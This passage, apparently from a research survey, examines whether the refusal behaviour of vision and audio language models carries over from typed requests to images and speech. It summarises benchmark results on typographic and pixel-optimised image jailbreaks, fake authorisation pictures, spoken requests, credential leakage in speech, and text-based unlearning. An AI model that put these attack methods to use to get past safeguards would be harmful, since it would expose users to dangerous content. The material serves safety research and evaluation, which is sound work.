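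The shift persisted when the image came after the request, where the image cannot affect how a left-to-right model processes the request's words. In one model, adding the image's displacement to the internal states of text-only requests produced 21 more refusals per 100. Removing it from requests with an image produced 17 fewer, and a random displacement of the same size had neither effect. This supports the displacement account from the previous section, although here the displacement made the model stricter.

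The right baseline for a harmful request in an image is the same request typed as text, with a blank image attached. Without this baseline, we can't tell whether a change in refusals comes from the image's content or from the mere presence of an image.

### Requests written in the picture

FigStep (2025) and MM-SafetyBench (2024) helped make typographic images a standard test. FigStep presents harmful instructions as text in an image. MM-SafetyBench shows the written words either alone or over a generated picture. Developers have since replaced the models tested in the original papers, so those scores are mainly of historical interest.

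In a much larger recent comparison, writing the request into a picture made models safer on average. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 272 harmful aims with six kinds of jailbreak framing, such as fiction or academic analysis, and five kinds of accompanying picture. It tested 16 models on each combination twice, once with the instruction typed and once with it rendered as an image, giving 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time with typed instructions and 40.6% with rendered ones.

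A model that cannot read the picture also gives no harmful answer. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues calculated a second rate that leaves out the inputs a model misunderstood:

conditional success rate = successes / (all inputs − misunderstood inputs)

GPT-5 detected that the models misunderstood 4.1% of the rendered instructions and 0.4% of the typed ones. Excluding these raises the rates to 42.3% and 50.9% respectively, so they explain less than 2 points of the original 10-point gap.

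The models differed far more from one another than the two forms of instruction did on average:

| Model | Attack success rate, both forms | Gap between typed and rendered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 3.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 14.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 34.3 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.8% | 34.6 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6% | 50.5 points |
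| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 1.5 points |

Wang and colleagues give the size of each gap but not its direction. Typed instructions must have succeeded more often in all three models with gaps above 30 points, because the overall difference could not otherwise reach 10 points. By the same arithmetic, some of the smaller gaps among the 16 models must be in the opposite direction. GPT-5's gap is small in percentage points but large relative to its average success rate of 2.2%, which implies that one form succeeded about 4% of the time and the other about 0.4%.

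GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as the other models', which adds some uncertainty to the results. In *When Helpers Become Hazards*, a 2026 benchmark of everyday dangers, GPT-5 agreed with human safety judgements 83% of the time, while the older GPT-4o agreed 94% of the time. Disagreement at GPT-5's rate could outweigh a gap of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 2% and 78%.

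In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) found nearly the opposite with plain requests in seven languages. They drew three samples of 140 harmful English requests from a public dataset and machine-translated them into six other languages. In June 2025 they sent each request to three models, once as typed text and once as an image of a single line of black text on a white background. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers, first for typed requests and then for images.

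| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

The rate rose in 19 of the 21 combinations, but in English it changed little or, for Llama 4 Scout, fell. The large increases came mostly when an image was combined with a less widely used language. GPT-4.1 mini answered 1% of typed English requests harmfully, 2% of typed Slovenian ones and 5% of English images. For Slovenian images the rate was 21%, compared with about 6% if the effects of language and image added up, or about 10% if they added up in log-odds. Refusals of Slovenian requests fell from 79% for text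 to 54% for images. The model evidently failed to refuse many requests that it could read well enough to answer.

The typed requests came without a blank image, so part of the increase may come simply from the presence of an image. Derner and Batistič note that translation errors, or safeguards added by the companies that host the models, could also have affected the rates.

Jailbreak framing probably accounts for part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who used it in every input. Derner and Batistič ran a version of their test with a typed jailbreak prompt, and in English it again showed no general increase for images. The rates went from 1% to 2% for GPT-4.1 mini, fell from 21% to 14% for Llama 4 Scout, and stayed at 5% for Qwen2-VL. Once a typed jailbreak has overcome the refusal, an image can add less. Jailbreak framing may also be less effective when the model has to read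 it from an image.

### Telling a refusal from a failure to read

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) translated MM-SafetyBench into 12 languages and used GPT-4.1 Nano to judge the answers. PALO, which builds on LLaVA and learned most of its languages late in training, gave unsafe answers to up to 35% of typographic images in English and at most 4% of those in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu.

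PALO almost never refused the images in those scripts either. Its answers described scenes that weren't in the images or made no sense, which suggests that it had not read the words. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure", and the safety would disappear once a developer improved the model's ability to read text in images.

Qwen3-VL, which was trained on many languages at every stage, gave unsafe answers to 5% to 16% of the typographic images, depending on the languages used. For typed requests, the rate ranged from 3% in English to 16% in Bengali. Malik and colleagues attached a black image to the typed requests, so the blank-image problem affects this comparison less. On this benchmark, writing the request into a picture seems to make little difference to how often Qwen3-VL answers unsafely.

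They also conclude that Qwen3-VL is genuinely safe across languages because it refused between 4% and 21% of the typographic requests, but their figures do not establish this. The highest unsafe rate and the highest refusal rate add up to only 37%, so at least 63% of the answers were neither unsafe nor refusals. Some of those may be sensible, harmless replies and others misreadings. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask the model to transcribe each image and then count refusals only among the images it read correctly.

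### A harmful object beside vague text

When a request pairs a photograph of a weapon with a question about "this item", the model has to recognize the weapon rather than read its name, connect it with the question, and treat the pair as it would treat a request that names the weapon. Qwen3-VL-8B does this far less reliably than it refuses requests that contain harmful words, as the HoliSafe results in the previous section showed.

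Many tests that appear to measure this do not isolate it, because the text already gives the harm away and a model can refuse without looking at the picture. VLSBench, which a later section uses to test unlearned models, avoids such hints in the text. In *MMJailBench*, by contrast, the instruction always states the harmful aim and the picture only adds context. Its results therefore show how a picture affects the refusal of harmful words:

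| Accompanying picture | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature photograph | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

A picture of the danger made the models more likely to help, and a picture of a document that appeared to grant permission had the largest effect. Safety training would have to teach the model that anyone can produce such a picture, and that it does not prove anything about the person asking. Wang and colleagues found that one late layer of Gemma-3-12B attended less to the harmful words when the picture showed an authorisation document than when it showed a dangerous scene. They did not test whether altering the attention changed the answers, so this remains a correlation.

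The small effect of the blank picture here is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models shifted in both directions, because such shifts can cancel out in a pooled average.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the same scenes as text, captions and pictures, a useful comparison that most safety benchmarks lack. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 1.06% of one set of moral dilemmas as text, 1.03% as captions and 0.51% as pictures. On a second set, the rates were 0.55%, 0.91% and 0.06%. The lower refusal rates for pictures fit the other results, but a moral dilemma is not a harmful request, and the model rarely refused in any format.

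### Harmless parts with a harmful combination

In the example of the person at the cliff edge, no object or word matches anything the model learned to refuse, so the model has to work out what would happen if the person stepped back. A text-only model can learn to do this from written descriptions of dangerous situations, but a written description normally mentions the edge, which draws attention to it. In a photograph, the edge is one detail among many, and the user does not point it out.

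Several benchmarks, including SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output") and part of HoliSafe, pair a harmless image with harmless text to make a harmful request. Qwen3-VL-8B refused these requests in HoliSafe more often than it refused harmful images with harmless text, so harm that arises only from the combination is not always harder for a model to detect than an openly harmful image.

That comparison relies on a keyword count, which works badly here. The best answer to the question about stepping back is "No, you are at the edge of a cliff", which contains no refusal phrase and would count as a failure. A cautious model that refused to discuss photographs of people outdoors would get a perfect score. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) address part of the problem in *MME-Safety*, with a benchmark they ran on 17 models. They label how well hidden the risk is in the text and in the image separately.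 They also score whether the response works as an answer at all, whether it exposes anyone to actual risk, and how coherent any defensive behaviour is.

The labels are also open to question, because people may disagree about whether an ordinary photograph and an ordinary question are dangerous together. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) audits benchmarks of this type, including SIUO, HoliSafe and VSCBench. Training on such pairs may also lead a model to treat harmless scenes as dangerous. On MOSSBench, which measures that error, vision-language models refused innocent questions when the picture contained certain alarming details. A claim that a model handles combinations well therefore needs results from tests of both dangerous and harmless pairs.

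### Images altered by optimisation

Typed text is limited to tokens from a fixed list, while pixel values can change in very small steps. With access to a model's weights, a researcher can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a particular answer and adjust the image to make that answer more likely. The image need not contain any harmful content that a person could recognise. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that image encoders also retain weaknesses from their earlier training on images alone. Of the 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities they tabulated, 58 involved images or video and 9 involved audio.

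Refusal training in text can hardly prepare a model for an optimised image. When an image shows a harmful request as written text, the backbone may recover the same words it learned to refuse, and these can trigger the refusal. An optimised image can instead push the model's internal state wherever the optimisation leads, including regions that no typed request reaches. A blank image also shifts the internal state, but by an amount nobody chose.

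Malik and colleagues tested PALO and a similar model, Parrot, with optimised images and 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Llama Guard 4 classified the answers. Both models gave unsafe answers in every language tested. PALO did so at substantial rates even in Urdu and Bengali, where it had appeared safe because only 4% and 6% of its answers to typed harmful requests were unsafe. The two tests used different prompts, so their rates are not directly comparable, but PALO could clearly produce harmful text in both languages.

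These are small open models, and the method needs access to the weights, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems. Some changes to an image can be made without the weights. *Beyond Text*, a study of seven frontier models, found that attacks using altered inputs succeeded more than 75% of the time on models that had almost never failed on plain text.

### What developers publish about their newest models

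OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responded safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. The section on image inputs does not separate the requests by whether the harm is in the writing, the object or the combination, and it does not describe typed versions of the same requests. The results therefore show progress on harmful images, but not how much of the model's text-based safety carries over to them.

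Scores on OpenAI's image tests have been high for some time. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page of collected results, lists GPT-4o at 94.6 to 99.5 out of 100 across six categories of harm and GPT-5 with reasoning at 96.8 to 100. This is consistent with GPT-5's low attack success rate in *MMJailBench*. But the scores measure only whether responses are safe, so a model gets full credit for a safe response whether it refused the request or misread the image.

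Anthropic publishes less about refusals of harmful requests in images. The safety chapter of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has headings for harmful requests, child safety and mental health but none for harmful images, and the multimodal heading is in the capabilities chapter. The general tests may still include images. The shorter summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) show that both models accept images but give no refusal rate for them.

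Commercial systems often also have separate filters that can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable in those areas therefore measures the model and its filters together. In a test of its image generators, OpenAI distinguishes their effects by counting blocked generations separately from safe images.

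Testing whether refusals learned from text carry over to images requires measuring the model's own responses, without filters. Zhang and colleagues did this by running open models on their own hardware. OpenAI states that it ran the Astra card's benchmark of challenging conversations without system-level safeguards, but it does not repeat this statement in the image section. Filters can still protect users where refusals fail, though each type covers only some cases. Derner and Batistič recommend software that transcribes any writing in an image and passes it to an ordinary text filter. This would catch a written request for help with a forgery, but not a photograph of a weapon or a cliff edge, which has no writing to transcribe.

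## Refusals when the request is spoken

A spoken request for help with a forgery can use the same words as a typed one, but the recording also contains the speaker's voice and any background sounds. A model may therefore answer a spoken request that it would refuse if it were typed. It may also miss a danger that only the sound reveals, such as when someone asking how to use a power drill sounds like a child.

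Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of failure in their benchmark, *VoxSafeBench*. In Tier 1 (16,248 items), the risk is in the words. Each item comes as text, as clean speech and as speech with varied accents, ages and emotions, 30% of it over background noise or music. In Tier 2 (10,124 items), the words are harmless and the risk lies in who is speaking, how they sound or what is audible around them. The tiers cover 22 tasks on safety, fairness and privacy, in English and Chinese.

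The researchers ran eight model variants on every task. Five are open: Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio, Qwen3-Omni, and versions of Mimo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni that reason before answering. The closed ones are GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro.

### The same words, typed and spoken

The table shows two Tier 1 results, each in the order text, clean speech, varied speech. GPT-4o-Audio did not accept text alone.

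| Model | Harmful requests refused (English) | Credentials disclosed (both languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% → 98.5% → 98.2% | 66.8% → 62.9% → 65.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% → 94.3% → 93.9% | 81.2% → 74.9% → 75.6% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4% → 95.3% → 95.2% | 81.5% → 74.9% → 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% → 98.2% → 98.1% | 72.6% → 69.5% → 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6% → 98.4% → 98.1% | 67.0% → 61.7% → 63.5% |
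| GPT-4o-Audio | – → 97.0% → 97.3% | – → 60.9% → 58.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% → 92.2% → 91.5% | 68.5% → 89.8% → 90.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% → 92.1% → 92.3% | 23.9% → 77.7% → 81.2% |

Refusals of plain harmful requests carried over to speech. The open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them in both languages and in every form tested. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech than in text. The largest drop was for Gemini-3-Flash in Chinese, from 89.1% for text to 84.7% for varied speech. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that whether a model refuses a spoken request depends mainly on its backbone.

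The measure is lenient, because it counts any response that declines or redirects the user without giving harmful detail. Jailbreaks written for text often work when read aloud, as Chen and colleagues also found, so these rates do not measure how the models respond to deliberate attacks.

Gemini-3-Pro was the only model that gave credentials much protection in text, and that protection did not carry over to speech. In this task, a user gives an account number, a password or an API key (a code that lets software use a service) and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it. Any reply that repeats the value counts as a leak, even if it includes a warning. Gemini-3-Pro leaked 23.9% of credentials in text, 77.7% in clean speech and 81.2% in varied speech.

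Gemini-3-Pro's leakage in English rose from 19.4% for text to 81.1% for clean speech. Mishearing does not explain the rise. When Wang and colleagues asked the model whether English items contained sensitive information, its accuracy was 73.9% for text and 76.9% for clean speech. Gemini-3-Flash recognised the sensitive content in 98.0% of clean English clips and still leaked it in 88.8%.

The five open variants leaked slightly less in speech than in text, but they already leaked at least two thirds of credentials in text, so there was little protection for speech to weaken. The evidence that strong protection can fail in speech therefore comes from a single model. The rule is also debatable, since someone who dictates a card number may well want to hear it read back. But this cannot fully explain the results, because in speech the Gemini models also became worse at protecting secrets such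 as a health condition, which a user might ask them to turn into a public post. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed 8.0% of these secrets in text and 37.3% in clean speech.

Gemini-3-Pro's safety improves in one column and worsens in the other, so any general claim that speech weakens or preserves its safeguards is wrong. A developer can learn little about spoken passwords from a refusal rate for spoken weapons requests.

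### When the voice or the scene carries the risk

Tier 2 includes a child asking how to change a light bulb, a person with slurred speech asking for directions to drive home, and an adult asking about graphic horror films while a child talks in the background. A text model and then a human reviewer checked that each transcript was harmless on its own. *AOR-Bench* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which sound can make a seemingly harmful request innocent.

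Before each item, the models received a reminder that the right response may depend on the speaker, the delivery and the background. It didn't specify which cue was present or how to respond to it. People rarely give a voice assistant such a reminder, so performance in ordinary use could be worse.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the responses into direct answers, answers with a warning, refusals, and a remainder of broken or generic replies. A response counted as safe if it mentioned the cue and then either warned the user or declined:

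safe response rate = (warnings + refusals) / all responses

To check that the expected behaviour was reasonable, Wang and colleagues also gave three text models the transcript with a sentence such as "The speaker is a child" added, and took the safest result. The table shows the results for children's voices in both languages. In the last column, the models only had to say whether the voice was a child's or an adult's.

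| Model | Answered directly | Responded safely | Identified the child when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 33.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 98.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.2% | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 81.0% | 18.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.8% | 49.3% | 87.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.5% | 39.5% | 83.1% |
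| Text models with the cue in writing | 7.5% | 92.5% | – |

Even the better scores include many answers that a parent might not consider safe. In English, Gemini-3-Pro declined or redirected the child in 18.5% of cases and warned the child but still answered in another 15.5%. Kimi-Audio's low rate of direct answers is misleading because most of its responses were broken or generic and did not mention a child.

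Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, also found that the speaker's apparent age made little difference when requests were openly harmful. Five synthetic voices, varying in apparent age and sex, read the same requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The model answered unsafely between 68.3% and 72.1% of the time, with no significant difference between any two voices. For requests that would harm the speaker, the rate for both child voices was 80.6%, no lower than for the adult voices.

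### Hearing a cue and acting on it

A model that gives a child drilling instructions may not have noticed the child, may have noticed and carried on regardless, or may not treat the situation as dangerous at all. Wang and colleagues separate these explanations with the direct question about the cue and a test in which the same model gets the cue in writing. The results for Gemini-3-Pro show how much the answer depends on the cue:

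| Cue | Detected when asked | Safe response to the sound | Safe response with the cue in writing | Best text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% | 88.8% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| Bystanders during a private question | 91.5% | 94.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

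When the cue is a child's voice, a rough calculation suggests that failure to act on the cue explains more of the safety gap between sound and writing than failure to notice it. If Gemini-3-Pro noticed the child in 83.1% of requests and responded safely in 85.0% of those cases, as it does when the cue is written, it would respond safely to about 71% of all requests. The actual figure is 39.5%. Missed cues would therefore account for about 14 points of the 45.5-point gap, and failure to act on detected cues for about 31. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni, the same calculation gives 5 points for missed cues and 35 for failure to act on detected ones.

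The calculation probably underestimates the hearing problem. Kimi-Audio and Mimo-Audio scored about 1% on a question with only two answers, which would be almost impossible unless nearly all the clips were of children. A model inclined to answer "child" would then score well even if it could hear little difference between the voices of children and adults. On a separate question with three age groups, Qwen3-Omni scored 59.0% and Gemini-3-Pro 76.0%, compared with 95.0% for people.

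In a long conversation, a model also has to keep recognising that the speaker is a child. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), which uses recordings of real children, separately reports how many children a model places above the age limit at least once. This figure is more relevant if a single wrong judgement can unlock adult content.

Still, a failure to recognize children's voices does not by itself easily explain the results for Qwen3-Omni without reasoning, which identified 90.0% of the children when asked but responded safely to only 0.5%. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. According to Wang and colleagues, its analysis of individual layers shows that early layers encode the sound of the voice and middle layers, which focus on the content, progressively suppress it.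 A direct question about the voice might keep that information in use, while a question about a drill might not.

Stating in text that the speaker is angry raised Gemini-3-Pro's share of safe responses only from 16.3% to 32.0%. Wang and colleagues call this a knowledge gap, meaning that the model does not know to calm the speaker before explaining how to use a sharp knife. The low share could equally reflect a different standard of manners, since many people would find it odd if an assistant remarked on their mood when they asked about a kitchen knife.

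The good result for bystanders also warrants some caution, because Gemini-3-Pro responded safely slightly more often than it detected background speech. Some of its warnings may therefore not have depended on hearing anyone. The reminder had mentioned other speakers, and a model that always warned people before discussing a pregnancy or a layoff would score well on this task.

Most Tier 2 speech is synthetic. As a check, three adults recorded the scripts for anger, a child in the background, disturbing background audio and bystanders. The average results changed by no more than 3.2 points. Nobody re-recorded the main child-voice items with real children. Listeners correctly identified 98.5% of a sample of the synthetic child voices, so the voices are recognisable but not necessarily realistic.

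### Why other studies find weaker safety in speech

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, found that Phi-4-multimodal refused only about 50% of unsafe spoken prompts and Qwen2-Audio 46%. They used 1,400 prompts in 14 categories, all read in the same synthetic American female voice. These refusal rates seem to contradict the rates above 91% in *VoxSafeBench*.

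Their scoring is "comprehension-aware". A judge model first decides whether the response shows that the model understood the request, and only those responses count. The judge then assigns one of four labels: an explicit refusal, a harmless answer that is not a refusal, a risky answer with warnings, or a harmful answer. From these come three rates:

refusal rate = explicit refusals / understood requests

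safe response rate = harmless non-refusals / understood requests

attack success rate = (risky answers + harmful answers) / understood requests

The comprehension check keeps a model from getting credit for safety when it didn't understand the request, the problem that Malik and colleagues found with images of text. But the percentages for the individual categories imply that the check removed only about 4% of Phi-4's responses and 9% of Qwen2-Audio's, far too few to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

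Different definitions of refusal explain most of the gap with *VoxSafeBench*. Phi-4 gave harmless non-refusals to 39.6% of the requests and Qwen2-Audio to 41.9%, and *VoxSafeBench* would count many of these as refusals. Adding them to the explicit refusals brings the totals to about 90% and 88%, only slightly below the open models in *VoxSafeBench*. On controversial topics, Phi-4 explicitly refused 10% of requests, answered 88% harmlessly and gave unsafe answers to 1%, so its low refusal rate there rarely meant an unsafe answer. Across all categories, the attack success rates were 9.9% for Phi-4 and 11.4% for Qwen2-Audio.

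The same issue may affect the gap that Chen and colleagues measured between typed and spoken requests. They counted refusal phrases, so some of the additional answers to spoken requests could have been harmless deflections.

Aloufi and colleagues also report that safety was worse in speech than in text, by a relative 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. The absolute change depends on which rate these percentages describe. If Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate rose by 31% to 11.4%, it rose by less than 3 percentage points, from 8.7%. If its refusal rate fell by 31% to 46.2%, it fell by 21 points, from 67%.

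The judging adds further uncertainty. In a sample of 50, the judge model in this evaluation matched a human annotator, who was one of the paper's authors, on 85% of all labels but only 68% of the four-level safety labels. If most disagreements were between refusals and harmless answers, the attack success rates would hardly change, but disagreements over what counts as risky could change a rate of 10% considerably. For *VoxSafeBench*, three judge models and three people agreed well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.78), but on Tier 2 responses rather than the plain refusals compared here.

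The choice of model can matter more than the language or input type. *RedVox* (2026) estimates the effect of each separately, using a statistical model that also accounts for differences between prompts and speakers. The odds of a harmful response were 30 times as high for the open model Voxtral as for OpenAI's GPT-realtime2. If GPT-realtime2 responded harmfully 1% of the time, Voxtral would do so about 23% of the time.

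The effect of input type was smaller but still significant. Text alone had the lowest odds of a harmful response, with an odds ratio of 0.38. At that ratio, a model that answers 10% of spoken requests harmfully would do so for about 4% of typed ones. For a model at 1%, the difference would be less than a percentage point. The effect varied by model and was large for Phi-4 and Voxtral. *VoxSafeBench* included neither, which may be one reason it found so little loss.

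Some conditions in *RedVox* used silent audio, so the request was presumably typed. Both the audio and the spoken conditions had higher odds of unsafe responses than text alone, so part of the effect may come from attaching any audio, much like the effect of a blank image. A comparison of typed and spoken requests should therefore include a typed request with a silent clip.

The kind of request matters too. Han and colleagues paired spoken requests with short videos filmed from the user's point of view, as smart glasses would record them. The share of text answers that were unsafe ranged from 15.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to 86.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave unsafe answers to 76.6% of the requests. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the same model answered 20% of plain spoken requests without a refusal phrase, so the difference must come from the requests, the video or the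 scoring.

Many of these requests depend on the scene, such as one about secretly recording a person in view. Han and colleagues separately asked the models what the user wanted to do and whom it could harm. Models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood by this measure and 24.4% of the rest. For the open models, most unsafe answers were to requests whose harm they had not understood. Gemini-3-Flash understood 70.7% of the requests and still answered half of those. All of the requests were spoken, so the high rates of unsafe answers don't show that typed requests would have been safer.

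### Accents and ordinary variation in voices

In *VoxSafeBench*, varying the voice changed average English refusal rates by less than 1 point compared with clean speech and lowered the Chinese rates by at most 3.4 points. The use of a single voice in Aloufi and colleagues' evaluation therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

An average over many accents can still hide a problem with one of them. Aloufi and colleagues recorded how severe the responses were to 350 unsafe prompts, each spoken in 48 versions that kept the same words but varied in accent, gender and emotion. Phi-4 showed its clearest disparities between African accents and English or American ones. Qwen2-Audio showed its largest between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. Mishearing could explain some of these differences.

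*VoxSafeBench* may understate such problems because it excluded any clip in which speech-recognition software got more than 5% of the words wrong. The filter was meant to ensure that the models could understand the audio, but it removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. Speakers whose words are hardest for software to recognise are therefore less well represented, and a refusal that depends on recognising words is most likely to fail for them.

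### What developers publish about voice models

For its 2024 GPT-4o system card, OpenAI tested transfer directly by converting its text safety tests to speech and comparing the results. The model avoided unsafe responses in 99% of text cases and 100% of audio cases, and avoided unnecessary refusals in 89% and 91%. OpenAI also found no variation in safety behaviour across 27 English voices from many countries. It cautioned that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use.

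OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares newer voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time, with the models behind the older Advanced Voice Mode. It does not compare spoken requests with typed ones. On synthetic spoken prompts, the safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.97 for illicit behaviour, from 0.72 to 0.98 for self-harm, and from 0.57 to 0.84 for mental health. The mental health score was the new main model's lowest on this set.

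The size of these gains is hard to interpret because OpenAI concentrated the tests on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly. The tests also allowed GPT-Live to hand complex work to other OpenAI models, so the scores are for the combined system. On a second test, which uses prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored between 0.82 and 0.97. OpenAI describes transcribing the audio in this test before generating the response, so it is unclear whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. Testers also tried child-like voices, without the system's additional safeguards, but the card gives no separate score for them.

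Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card for a voice model, gives scores for spoken reasoning and conversation but none for the safety evaluations it describes, some by people and some by software. Google built Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro, the model that protected most credentials in text and leaked most of them in speech.

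## Unlearning harmful behaviour with text and testing it with images

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning harmful behaviour also makes the harmful answer less likely, so it might still protect a model when an image fails to trigger a refusal. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues tested this early on in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024). They reasoned that if a shared backbone no longer generates harmful text, it should not generate it in response to an image either.

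They used two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, and changed only the backbone. For text unlearning, they used harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they trained other copies on images paired with text, using either the same unlearning method or plain refusal training. Two of the three tests used images. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs innocuous text with altered images, and miniJailBreakV collects many kinds of image-and-text attack.

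The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard marked as unsafe, and the second is the share without a refusal phrase.

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% / 48.4% | 75.7% / 91.0% | 37.5% / 66.4% |
| Unlearning with text | 6.0% / 3.6% | 7.5% / 8.0% | 1.8% / 5.1% |
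| Unlearning with FigStep images | 11.1% / 31.6% | 28.5% / 43.8% | 21.0% / 33.4% |
| Refusal training with FigStep images | 15.1% / 43.3% | 61.1% / 89.6% | 38.2% / 58.6% |
| Refusal training with JailbreakV images | 9.8% / 24.4% | 7.9% / 8.3% | 6.8% / 0.0% |

Unlearning with text brought every rate below 8% and took 2.2 hours of training, compared with 14.7 hours for unlearning with images. The results were slightly better on LLaVA-1.6. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that unlearning with images offers no added benefit.

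Their comparison does not support that conclusion, because the FigStep images are all typographic while the typed requests were far more varied. When they used the more diverse JailbreakV images, even plain refusal training came close to unlearning with text. They acknowledge that the narrow range of the image data may explain the difference. The experiment does show that unlearning with varied text can protect against attacks that use images, at least on these tests.

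### The three terms of the loss

Section 1 gave the loss that Balaji and colleagues took over from this study. Written with probabilities instead of cross-entropies, it is:

L = 0.5 · log p(harmful answer) − log p(refusal) + KL(original model ‖ current model, on normal data)

Training minimizes L. Chakraborty and colleagues included the refusal term to keep replies meaningful, partly because some evaluation tools search for phrases such as "I cannot assist with this".

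As training goes on, the refusal term weakens and the harmful-answer term strengthens. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, the slope of log p with respect to its own score is 1 − p. The refusal term therefore pushes less as p approaches 1 and stops once the model reliably refuses. The harmful-answer term pushes down with a strength of 0.5 · (1 − p), which grows as the token becomes less likely and reaches 99% of its maximum at p = 0.01. Since log p has no lower limit, only the other two terms keep the model from producing nonsense.

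Text-based unlearning can preserve a model's ordinary abilities, but this depends on the training settings. In the original study, Chakraborty and colleagues trained small added matrices and left the original weights fixed, and accuracy on questions about images hardly changed (68.2% before, 68.5% after). Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, repeated the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B but retrained all the weights of the backbone. Their model scored 99% or more on several safety measures but 0 on two tests of general ability, where it kept repeating itself.

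Ordinary benchmarks may also miss some of the damage from unlearning. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hidden loss of answer quality in unlearned models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and proposes a method that restores over 98% of the original quality.

### When the question gives the picture away

Hu and colleagues doubted that text training had solved the problem of harmful images, because in many image benchmarks the text of the question already reveals the danger.

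They call this visual leakage and define it with a safety judge J, which classifies a text T and an image I. A pair leaks if J marks it as unsafe and also marks the text alone as unsafe:

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

They applied this to four benchmarks with Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge. In VLSafe, 91.4% of the pairs were unsafe, and 91.1% were unsafe both as pairs and as text alone. The two figures differed by less than 1 percentage point in all four benchmarks.

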